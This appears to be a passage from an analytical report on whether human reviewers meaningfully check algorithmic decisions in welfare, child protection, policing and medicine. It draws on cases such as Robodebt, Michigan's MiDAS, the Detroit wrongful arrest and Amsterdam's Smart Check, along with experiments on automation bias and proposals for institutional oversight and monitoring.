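| What the system computed | Risk of mistakes in a claim | Discrepancies, and often the fraud finding | A debt, often from averaged income | Mismatch between diagnosis and treatment |
| What the reviewer saw | The claim, but not the score | The flagged case, if it reached her | Usually nothing before the demand | A batch of claims, as reported |
| How long she had | No known limit per file | None in computer-only cases | None in most cases | 1.2 seconds on average, as reported |
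| What she could change | The allowance, under strict rules | The finding, if she had the case | Little before the demand | Each denial, at least formally |
| Who established the pattern | The data-protection authority | Staff and claimants' lawyers, then the state's review | Government lawyers, then Amato's case | Journalists |

Some of these failures are weaker evidence against human discretion than others. The computer-only findings in Michigan and most of the Robodebt demands had no human reviewer, so they show what can happen without discretion, not that reviewers defer too readily. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna had doctors sign off without time to exercise judgment, which would fail most of the legal tests of meaningful human involvement.

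The Dutch officials and Michigan's investigators provide more relevant evidence because they handled individual cases. Some failures, such as the missing reminders, were their own or at least their offices'. But the strict Dutch law and Michigan's averaging of wages were policies, and officials who disagreed with them had to persuade their superiors. More discretion might have helped in both places if it had let officials overlook a trivial mistake or demand proof of weekly earnings. Neither power would have helped them discover that the Dutch model was selecting people without Dutch nationality far more often than others.

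### The moral crumple zone

In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's security camera with his old driving-licence photograph. Detectives then put his picture in a line-up of six, and a security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft picked him out.

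Representatives of the three companies behind the system quickly blamed the police for a poor investigation, as Green recounts. The following year, Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television and said that facial recognition had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, despite having had only limited control over it. She names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly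 had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they no longer understood. Much of the public discussion focused on their mistakes.

The Detroit detectives fit this description only in part. They had months between the match and the arrest, and the report they received warned that a match was only a lead and did not justify arresting anyone. They could have checked where Williams had been. It was reasonable to discipline them, and Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly, but he objects that the blame stopped there. The chief and the vendors had chosen to use a system with known weaknesses on Black faces in a mostly Black city, and by the chief's own estimate it was wrong 96 percent of the time. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to changes that no single detective could have made. Under the agreement, officers would no longer make arrests based only on a facial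 recognition match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

In the benefit scandals, by contrast, front-line workers mostly escaped blame. The Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million. The Dutch government resigned, but nearly all its ministers stayed in office as caretakers for another year. An Australian inquiry found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of the department that ran Robodebt, had breached the public service's code of conduct. In September 2025 the Australian government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million. Michigan moved the director of its unemployment agency to special projects and, in a separate case, settled with claimants for $20 million, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

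Debra Singleton, who ran the unit that collected the money, was probably the person in Michigan who best fit Elish's description. Claimants sued her although she had no part in the fraud findings and no power to stop collection. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan dismissed the claim against her but let the claims continue against Moffet-Massey, Geskey and two contractors that had helped build and introduce MiDAS. The contractors argued that they had not caused the harm, but the judge found enough evidence to leave that question for a trial. An appeals court later ruled for the agency's supervisors because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

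A moral crumple zone may therefore be a greater danger after a single dramatic mistake, with one victim and one arresting officer. When a system makes tens of thousands of similar mistakes, it is much harder to blame them on one employee's carelessness. But managers may still avoid blame until somebody collects the cases and shows that they are similar.

### Does a reviewer shield the people in charge?

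Green argues that policies requiring human review shift responsibility from vendors and agency leaders to the people who operate the system. When a decision goes badly, managers can blame the reviewer. He thinks this would be a problem even if review were reliable, because leaders would still have less reason to answer for their choice of system. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, similarly argues that companies can satisfy the law by setting up a review department, whose staff take on responsibility for decisions without gaining any power over the technology.

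The events in Detroit support this argument, but those in Michigan show its limits. In the computer-only cases, there was no careless reviewer to blame, and the agency's supervisors still won in court. Removing the reviewer does not make the people in charge accountable, because that requires a law that forbids what they did and evidence of what they knew.

A named reviewer can also help the person affected. If a caseworker decides that a claimant committed fraud, the claimant can ask her why, show her a payslip, and appeal against the reasons she gives. Claimants in Michigan had trouble reaching such a reviewer. If they called the collections unit with a question about the fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers.

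The questionnaires and fraud findings that MiDAS sent those claimants did carry a name, Moffet-Massey's, under the words "authorized by", but she had not examined their cases. A named official helps a claimant only if that official knows the case and can change the result. Naming such a person need not excuse anyone else. The caseworker can still be held responsible for ignoring a payslip, and the director for a rule that treats a quarter's wages as if the claimant had earned them evenly over the quarter.

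## Can training, interface design or more time make human review work better?

Reviewers with the authority to change an algorithm's result still have to recognise when they should. Researchers have tested many ways to help them, mostly in short experiments where the researchers choose which advice will be wrong. The results are easy to misread because a design that helps people reject wrong advice may also make them reject correct advice.

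### Explanations

Many systems now give reasons for their output. In principle, a call worker who reads that a drug conviction raised a family's score can check whose conviction it was.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on 240 people judging the prices of used cars. An AI that was right 75 percent of the time advised them, based on each car's photographs and specifications. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. But participants overrode only about 38 to 40 percent of the wrong advice, with or without an explanation. Explanations still improved decisions on average, because most of the advice was right. They may therefore be worth providing even if they don't help people catch the model's errors.

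Doctors don't seem to do much better. Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, also tested whether explanations would help. They randomly assigned clinicians at hospitals in 13 American states to see an AI's predictions with or without explanations, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). Some explanations showed plainly that the AI was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not restore the clinicians' accuracy, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support without explanations raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2 to 72.3 percent. Adding explanations did not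 significantly improve accuracy further, but it did make the clinicians more trusting and confident.

The format of an explanation matters, but no format is safest for everyone. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched to an AI's wrong suggestion. With text explanations, people without experience of AI switched 73.3 percent of the time, and people with experience switched 36.9 percent of the time. Experienced people switched most often with bar charts, at 59.0 percent of the time.

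One reason for these results is that people often take an explanation as a sign that the system is competent and don't examine its content. Even a careful reader may have nothing to compare it with. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on advice depends more on whether they can verify it independently. The words "criminal history in the household" give the call worker little to verify. If she also has a link to the court record, which includes the offender's date of birth, she can discover that the conviction belongs to another man.

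### Deciding before seeing the score

If people accept advice because they haven't thought about the case, an agency could make them think first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. With cognitive forcing, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, or had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

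| Share who chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals where the AI was right (calculated from the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but participants still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because participants also lost some of the benefit of correct advice (last row). These rough estimates imply that the value of cognitive forcing depends on how often the AI is wrong. If it had been wrong on 5 percent of meals instead of 25 percent, cognitive forcing would have added about 1 correct answer per 100 meals and lost nearly 5.

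People also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. An agency that asks its staff which screen they prefer may therefore choose the less safe one. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved performance on the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But all groups got better at spotting the ingredient to remove. The participants were online volunteers earning $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, so they had little at stake.

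Professionals who decide first may simply defend their decision, as the teams in Douglas County usually did. CNIL reviews research in which advice influenced people less when it contradicted their opinion, although that was when they had the most to gain from it.

Making people decide first also takes time, which reviewers often lack. But more time may not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and errors in the AI's recommendations still lowered their scores. Extra time helps most when reviewers can use it to find information that isn't in the software's summary, for example by reading the original record or phoning the school.

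### Showing doubt and recommending less

A system could also flag outputs when its confidence is low. If that confidence is well calibrated, about 60 percent of the outputs marked 60 percent certain will be right, so reviewers can concentrate on those and spend less time on outputs marked 95 percent. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of their screen that displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, and found no significant difference between this version and the one with explanations alone.

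Mishra and colleagues tried a less direct signal of doubt. They showed some participants the AI's separate price assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Participants did not become more careful when the assessments disagreed, but they followed the AI more often when the assessments agreed, although it was right 75 percent of the time in both situations. Because people may treat agreement as proof that the AI is right, the researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

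Another option is for the AI to give people a descriptive flag instead of a recommended response. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental-health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the biased AI gave only a descriptive flag, their decisions remained unbiased.

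This change is easy to make, since an agency only has to reword a screen, but it may not help everywhere. These participants were unbiased to begin with, so ignoring the AI was the best thing they could do. If a model is more accurate than the staff who use it, weakening its influence will also reduce its benefits. Replacing "investigate" with a plain description makes most sense when a county has reason to think its workers' judgment is good or its threshold is bad.

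### Training and practice

General lessons about AI's mistakes have a mixed record. Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Pakistan could still be misled by flawed advice, and because the trial had no untrained group, we can't tell whether the course helped somewhat. A more specific warning may work better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduced the bias they picked up from it. The samples, diseases and AI were fictitious, so participants had no medical knowledge to draw on. Doctors who already know that software makes mistakes may gain less from a warning.

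Practice on known errors would teach people what a particular system's mistakes look like. The county could take 50 old calls, correct the records in 40 and leave a real fault in the other 10, such as a stranger's conviction or four missing reports. A call worker would screen all 50 and then see which faults she had missed and which scores she had wrongly rejected. She needs both kinds of feedback, because otherwise she could do well by rejecting every score. Airports use a similar method with baggage screeners, adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and telling the screener afterwards.

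The training has to be updated as the software changes, since an exercise built around missing reports may be of little use once developers have fixed the query that missed them. The training also covers only faults that somebody has already found. If trainers believe predicted cost is a good measure of illness, they will mark a doctor wrong for questioning it.

### A second reviewer

Teams made the decisions in the Colorado child-protection trial, but the trial did not compare teams with individuals, so it can't show how much the discussion contributed. A simple calculation gives some idea of what a second reviewer could add. It uses the earlier example of a model that gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, with reviewers who each reverse half of those errors and 2 percent of the correct outputs.

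| Rule for reversing an output | Errors fixed | Errors created | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 50 | 18 | 32 |
| Either of two independent reviewers can reverse it | 75 | 36 | 39 |
| Two independent reviewers must both agree | 25 | Under 1 | About 25 |
| A supervisor approves 90% of the reviewer's correct reversals and half of her wrong ones | 45 | 9 | 36 |
| The same supervisor, but a fifth of requests are never made | 36 | 7 | 29 |

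Doubling the number of reviewers removes just seven more errors here, and only if the reviewers judge independently. Two people who look at the same score before they talk may make the same mistake. An agency that wants an independent second opinion should have both reviewers write down their views before either hears the other's.

Approval rules can improve overrides if supervisors can reliably tell right ones from wrong ones. But in the last row, the need to ask deters the reviewer from making a fifth of her requests, and the agency does worse than if it had let her override without approval. Workers may hold back to avoid blame or an argument with a busy supervisor. Even with an approval rule, Allegheny's workers overrode 34 percent of their mandatory labels, but nobody knows how many more they would have overridden without it, or whether those overrides would have been right.

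Requiring written reasons creates the same pressure in a milder form. Writing them can make a worker notice that she has no good argument, and can give a supervisor something to examine later. The requirement can also become a formality, as in Kentucky, where a few words were enough. If an agency asks for reasons only when staff disagree with the software, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. The agency could reduce the pressure to agree by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where staff agree.

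### Learning to defer

In the arrangements discussed so far, a person reviews every case. An alternative, which computer scientists call learning to defer, is to send her only the cases where she is likely to do better than the model. The idea has some support from a study of radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues, who concluded that it was usually better to have either the radiologist or the AI assess an X-ray than to combine their assessments.

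Developers need past cases for which they have the model's output, a decision that a person made without seeing it, and the outcome. From these they train a system to estimate two probabilities for a new case *x*: *m*(*x*), the chance that the model is wrong, and *h*(*x*), the chance that the person is wrong. They also choose a number *k* for the cost of her time. The system sends the case to her if:

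*m*(*x*) > *h*(*x*) + *k*

Suppose *k* is 5 percentage points. For a family with ten years of records, the estimates might be 8 percent for the model and 15 percent for the worker, so the case stays with the model. For a family that moved to the county last month, the estimates might be 30 percent for the model and 18 percent for the worker. That case goes to the worker, because 30 is more than 18 plus 5.

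The method fails when the model is wrong but the routing system estimates that an error is unlikely. Suppose a faulty query hides four earlier reports about a mother. Her family now looks like thousands of others with no history, for whom the model was nearly always right, so the routing system estimates a 3 percent chance of error and leaves the decision to the model. A worker might have opened the file and found the reports, but she never receives the case. The routing system can't correct for this because it uses the same faulty data as the model.

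A bad target causes a similar failure. The hospital that ranked patients by predicted cost had accurate predictions. A system trained to estimate errors in cost would therefore have classified the scores as reliable, and left many of the Black patients whose illness they understated without human review. Selective labels add to the problem, because developers can't measure how often workers close cases wrongly.

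Where the law requires a person to make the decision, an agency can't formally leave any cases to the model. It could still use the method to decide when to show workers a recommendation and when to let them judge alone. But if it stops asking people to review the supposedly easy cases, those decisions may become fully automated in practice, which would make rules such as Article 22 relevant again. Workers would also lose the routine cases on which they learned the job.

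### Do people lose the skill to check?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The doctors then used AI on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

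That is a worrying drop in three months, but the study was not a randomised comparison of doctors with and without exposure to AI. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. But the later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the drop more striking. The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so hurried inspections may explain some of the drop. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall, nor did the share of patients in whom doctors found cancer.

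A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI, and counted how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Share of examinations with a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
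|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they started using it, although the experienced doctors' performance could have fallen by roughly five points, given the margin of error. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

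Both results could be correct, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would not help much in a hospital that plans to keep its system, because its doctors need to be able to work without AI whenever the system fails.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 examinations. In examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, while those who started with low rates showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the research team included developers of the system. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial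 endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better when they later worked independently than those who trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

Colonoscopy may be an unusually good setting for learning from a machine, because the doctor can immediately look at a spot the AI marks and often send a sample to a laboratory. A call worker who sees a score of 18 may never find out whether it was right. The colonoscopy studies therefore offer little reassurance about Allegheny workers who have never screened a call without a score.

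Regular unassisted work could preserve skill, but it could harm the people whose cases are handled without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 percent when they did not. At those rates, about 8 in every 100 patients examined without AI for practice would have a missed adenoma that AI would have helped the doctor find. The benefit of AI has often been smaller in everyday use, and where it is, practising without AI would lead to fewer missed adenomas. A child-protection agency could avoid most of the harm by having workers practise on old cases.

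### Bainbridge's irony

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in industrial plants and other automated systems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check the machine's work. The operator also loses practice at the task but has to take over when something goes wrong, which is when the task is hardest.

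How serious this is depends on what the reviewer has to do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for human oversight: taking over when the system fails or reaches its limits, detecting particular errors, and achieving better results with the system than either the person or the system would alone. Even the first requires someone who can still do the job.

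Private information is the best answer to Bainbridge on detecting errors. Suppose a model is right in 90 percent of 1,000 cases and a worker in 80 percent. If she decides every case on her own, errors double from 100 to 200. But suppose that in 50 of the cases she learns a decisive fact that the model lacks, and the model is wrong in 20 of those 50. If she overrides the model only where the fact shows that it is wrong, errors fall from 100 to 80. A worker who is less accurate than the model overall can therefore still reduce errors, provided she recognizes when she has learned something that matters.

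This is harder than it sounds. The less accurate bail judges gave too much weight to private information that did little to predict risk, and the Douglas County teams sometimes misjudged which facts their model used. An agency can help by listing which facts the model used and which it left out, and by telling workers which of their reasons for overriding it turned out to be good. But the list could also discourage workers from opening the records, the risk that De-Arteaga and colleagues raised. Private information also becomes scarcer as models use more data. If the county gives its software a transcript of the teacher's call, the worker can no longer assume that the software has no information about Sam's grandmother.

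### What to change first

When an error is visible in a single file, like the stranger's conviction in the file of Sam's father, the most promising remedy is to make the original evidence easy to check. The county could show the birth dates beside the conviction and give the worker time to compare them. Practice on similar errors should help her look in the right place. She could also write down her concerns about the call before she sees the score, although she would then probably rely less on good scores as well as bad ones. There is weaker evidence that explanations and confidence figures help, unless they lead her to something she can verify.

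The extra time need not be expensive. If the county screens 12,000 calls a year, spending five more minutes on each would take 1,000 hours, or a little over half of one full-time job. But the time is useful only if the worker is allowed to act on what she finds.

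## What can catch the errors that individual reviewers miss?

Showing birth dates beside a conviction may help a call worker catch a case of mistaken identity. It won't help her discover that the county chose a poor outcome for its model to predict, or that the model's false alarms fall mostly on one group of families. Somebody has to examine the model before the county uses it, and later examine thousands of decisions together, to find such faults.

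### Keeping bad tools out

The surest protection against a faulty model is not to use it, so gatekeeping lets an agency adopt a tool only after showing that the tool weighs the right considerations. The case for this requirement starts by comparing the model with the officials who would use it. If the model predicts better than they do, and spreads its mistakes at least as fairly, they should generally accept its predictions. If it predicts worse, they should work without it until its developers have repaired it. A judge who suspects that a score is too high can't correct it herself, because she would have to guess how much to take off.

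The dilemma leaves out information that the worker has and the model lacks. That information can let even a worker who is less accurate than the model correct some of its errors. This justifies keeping a person alongside a good model, but not adopting a bad one.

Some facts should also stay out of a decision even if they predict well. The Opioid Risk Tool, a questionnaire from 2005, asks female patients whether they suffered sexual abuse before adolescence, and doctors have used high scores to refuse or withdraw pain relief. Patients have no control over such a fact. A stricter rule for tools that predict people's behaviour would therefore allow only facts about their own past actions, and only if they had a fair chance to know the possible consequences. An auditor can test which facts a tool uses without seeing its formula, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the prediction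 changes.

Sam's county would fail that test because its model uses his parents' welfare claims and mental-health treatment. The test makes good sense for prison sentences but may be too strict for child protection, where a visit is meant to keep a child safe, not to punish a parent. Still, the county should have to defend its choice of facts before it starts using the model.

### Green's two stages

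Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight to catch the errors that individual reviewers miss. An agency first writes a report justifying its use of an algorithm. The public or a democratically accountable body then reviews the report and must approve it before the agency may use the algorithm.

The report starts with red lines, meaning uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable. Green would ban police facial recognition on this ground. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much it can trust the algorithm. To be trusted, an algorithm must pass rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness on the task in question, predict something the agency can measure properly, and have code and training data that are open to inspection. The tests should be stricter when the stakes are higher.

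| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

A prison sentence requires a great deal of discretion. COMPAS's workings were secret, and nobody had validated it in Wisconsin when Loomis's case was decided, so under this scheme his judge should have sentenced him without it. The decision about Sam also requires discretion, but the county could use a well-tested model if the county showed that workers made better decisions with it. A trial like the one in Colorado could provide that evidence.

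The agency must also give evidence that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green wants everyone to presume that human review is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise. This reverses the usual burden of proof and makes it harder for managers to blame a caseworker for failing at a task when they never tested whether caseworkers could do it.

Green points to existing procedures for the second stage. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The city council discusses it at an open meeting and votes to approve or reject it. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how they responded, as they already do when they write regulations.

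### Testing people and models together

A model that passes every test on its own can still lead to unfair decisions. Even if it wrongly flags innocent people equally often in two groups, reviewers may clear more of the false flags in one group than in the other. An auditor who tested only the model would miss this difference.

In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, a post on a corporate-governance blog, the law professor Talia Gillis argues that regulators should assess and monitor the whole decision-making system. She notes that Canada's directive and Washington State's facial-recognition law both require a person to make the final decision, but require the software to be tested as if no person were involved.

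Gillis also describes a formal model, developed with Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, which shows that removing a protected characteristic such as gender from an algorithm can increase disparities if the person using it is biased. For example, suppose a manager wrongly believes that women do a job less well. If she knows that the software did not use gender, she may take ten points off every woman's score to make up for it. If gender had been included and had made no difference to the predictions, she would have less reason to adjust the scores. A design that is better for automated decisions may therefore be worse when a person makes the decision.

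Green suggests testing people and the model together in stages. Developers would first run laboratory experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, and then test the most promising versions with practitioners. At a minimum, the tests should compare people working alone, the model alone, and people using the model. They should include cases with known faults, since otherwise a reviewer who agrees with everything may appear to perform very well.

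Laboratory tests can still mislead, because volunteers don't face blame for a mistake and a tool's influence may change over time. An agency that gets good results in the laboratory should therefore introduce the tool for a random selection of cases first and keep measuring afterwards.

### Monitoring a system in use

Suppose Sam's county, which screens 12,000 calls a year, has approved its model. It first needs to keep records of each call. The software should save the facts it used, the version of the model, the score, and what the worker saw. The worker should add her decision and, if she overrode the software, her reason. The software should save the facts when it scores the call because records change, as some did in Allegheny before researchers recalculated the scores.

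The county also needs some decisions that the score has not influenced. It could randomly choose 600 calls a year and give the files to a second worker who sees neither the score nor the first decision. If she and a senior colleague conclude that 10 percent of the original decisions were wrong, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. The sample must include calls with low scores that the first worker closed, because nobody else is likely to look at those again. Re-reading a file can reveal a burn that the first worker overlooked or a conviction that belongs to someone else, though it can't reveal what a visit would have found.

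An analyst can then compare error rates between groups, and should do so separately for the original scores and the final decisions. Detecting a small gap may take many months of cases. If the gap is in the scores, the developers need to change the model. If it appears only in the decisions, the county needs to find out why workers treat the groups differently.

Override records can reveal faults that nobody thought to look for. Suppose that workers normally reject 5 percent of flags. In one year, 50 workers each handle 20 flags in which a criminal conviction raised the score. Each worker would be expected to reject one of these but rejects about two on average, a difference that nobody would find remarkable. Together, though, they reject 110 of the 1,000 flags, when the normal rate would usually produce between 37 and 63 rejections.

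The analyst still doesn't know whether the software or the workers are at fault, because workers can misjudge which facts a model uses, as some did in Douglas County. So she checks the court records for 40 flags that workers rejected and 40 that they accepted.

| Workers' response to the flag | Flags | Checked | Conviction belonged to someone else | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 110 | 40 | 30 | About 83 |
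| Accepted | 890 | 40 | 6 | About 134 |

These rough estimates suggest that the software attached the wrong person's conviction to more than 200 families, and that workers caught fewer than four in ten of these errors. That is poor protection for each family, but the 110 rejections were a very useful warning about the software because they were enough to lead the analyst to the other families. She would have learned nothing from them if workers had written "disagree with score" each time. She also can't assume that a model with few overrides is sound, since the doctors who used a score based on spending hardly corrected its racial bias.

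Successful appeals can help in the same way, mainly through the reasons they succeed. If three claimants win because the software averaged their wages, the agency should search for everyone else whose wages the software averaged, rather than wait for them to appeal. The share of appeals that succeed is less useful. It is a poor guide to the overall error rate because people with good evidence are more likely to appeal.

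Many agencies don't record complaints in enough detail for this. In an unfinished draft letter to its council, the City of Amsterdam counted 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how its work and income services had treated people. The city did not sort these complaints any further. Since 2020 it had recorded the word "discrimination" in the subject description of only four complaints. That count can't show whether discrimination was rare or staff described it in other words.

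Finally, the county has to name someone who can suspend the model, and decide in advance what would justify suspending it. In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise British students' grades, and about 40 percent received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The person who can suspend the county's model also needs a workable alternative. If no call worker can screen a family without a score, the county may keep using a faulty model because it has no replacement.

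### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to do much of this with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more applications with errors. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, and more than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people from facing debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

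The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city planned several stages of human review. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's official public entry for Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the decision. The city also planned training and written instructions to discourage staff from trusting the model too much.

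Before the model affected anybody, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results, which the journalists analysed with the city's help. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

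The city had to choose a measure of fairness to judge the model. The figures for its original model show how much the judgment depends on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
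| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No adjustment could have equalised every error rate between the two groups. The figures imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others in this data needed investigating. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of the people in each group who need investigating and 30 percent of those who don't. About 33 percent of its flags for Dutch applicants will be wrong, compared with 22 percent for the others, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants don't need investigating.

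The developers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, so that the model would associate non-Western nationality less with errors. This nearly removed the nationality gap. But the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and Lighthouse Reports found that the adjustment widened that gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

In 2023 the city tested the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that investigations increased while the share that proved justified barely changed. The city had trained the model on data in which over half of the cases were worth investigating, although caseworkers had been flagging only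 about 7 percent of people. The city had probably set the threshold for flagging too low, which it could easily have fixed.

The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. It is therefore uncertain which was better.

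The bias results may also be "inconclusive." If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 16 percent of the time. The city would have needed roughly 3,200 people of each sex to detect a gap of that size reliably. The real rates may have been higher, which would make the evidence stronger. Still, a short pilot could not have proved that the model was fair.

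The project's manager wanted about another year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. By then the city had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

The decision is easy to defend, since the city had promised a fairer and more effective system and could not show that it had one. The city also decided within months, while the national tax administration had used its risk model for more than six years. Smart Check's human reviewers contributed to the decision, because the city needed people to judge which flags were wrong. But the city found the pattern only by adding up their judgments and comparing groups.

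Amsterdam then returned to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times. If an agency vets only software, it may reject a flawed model in favour of something no better.

### What audits miss

An audit can mislead if its record of who was wrongly flagged is inaccurate. Amsterdam admitted that deciding whether an application was worth investigating involved subjective judgment. Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups, and 50 in each have made a real mistake. If investigators distrust the first group and search its files harder, they might find 45 of the mistakes there and 30 in the second. The records will then show 55 wrong flags in the first group and 70 in the second, so the model will seem to treat the first group better.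 Checking some claims at random would help, and so would hiding names and nationalities from the people who re-decide the sample. Neither would help if the law itself treats a trivial mistake as misconduct, as the Dutch childcare rules did.

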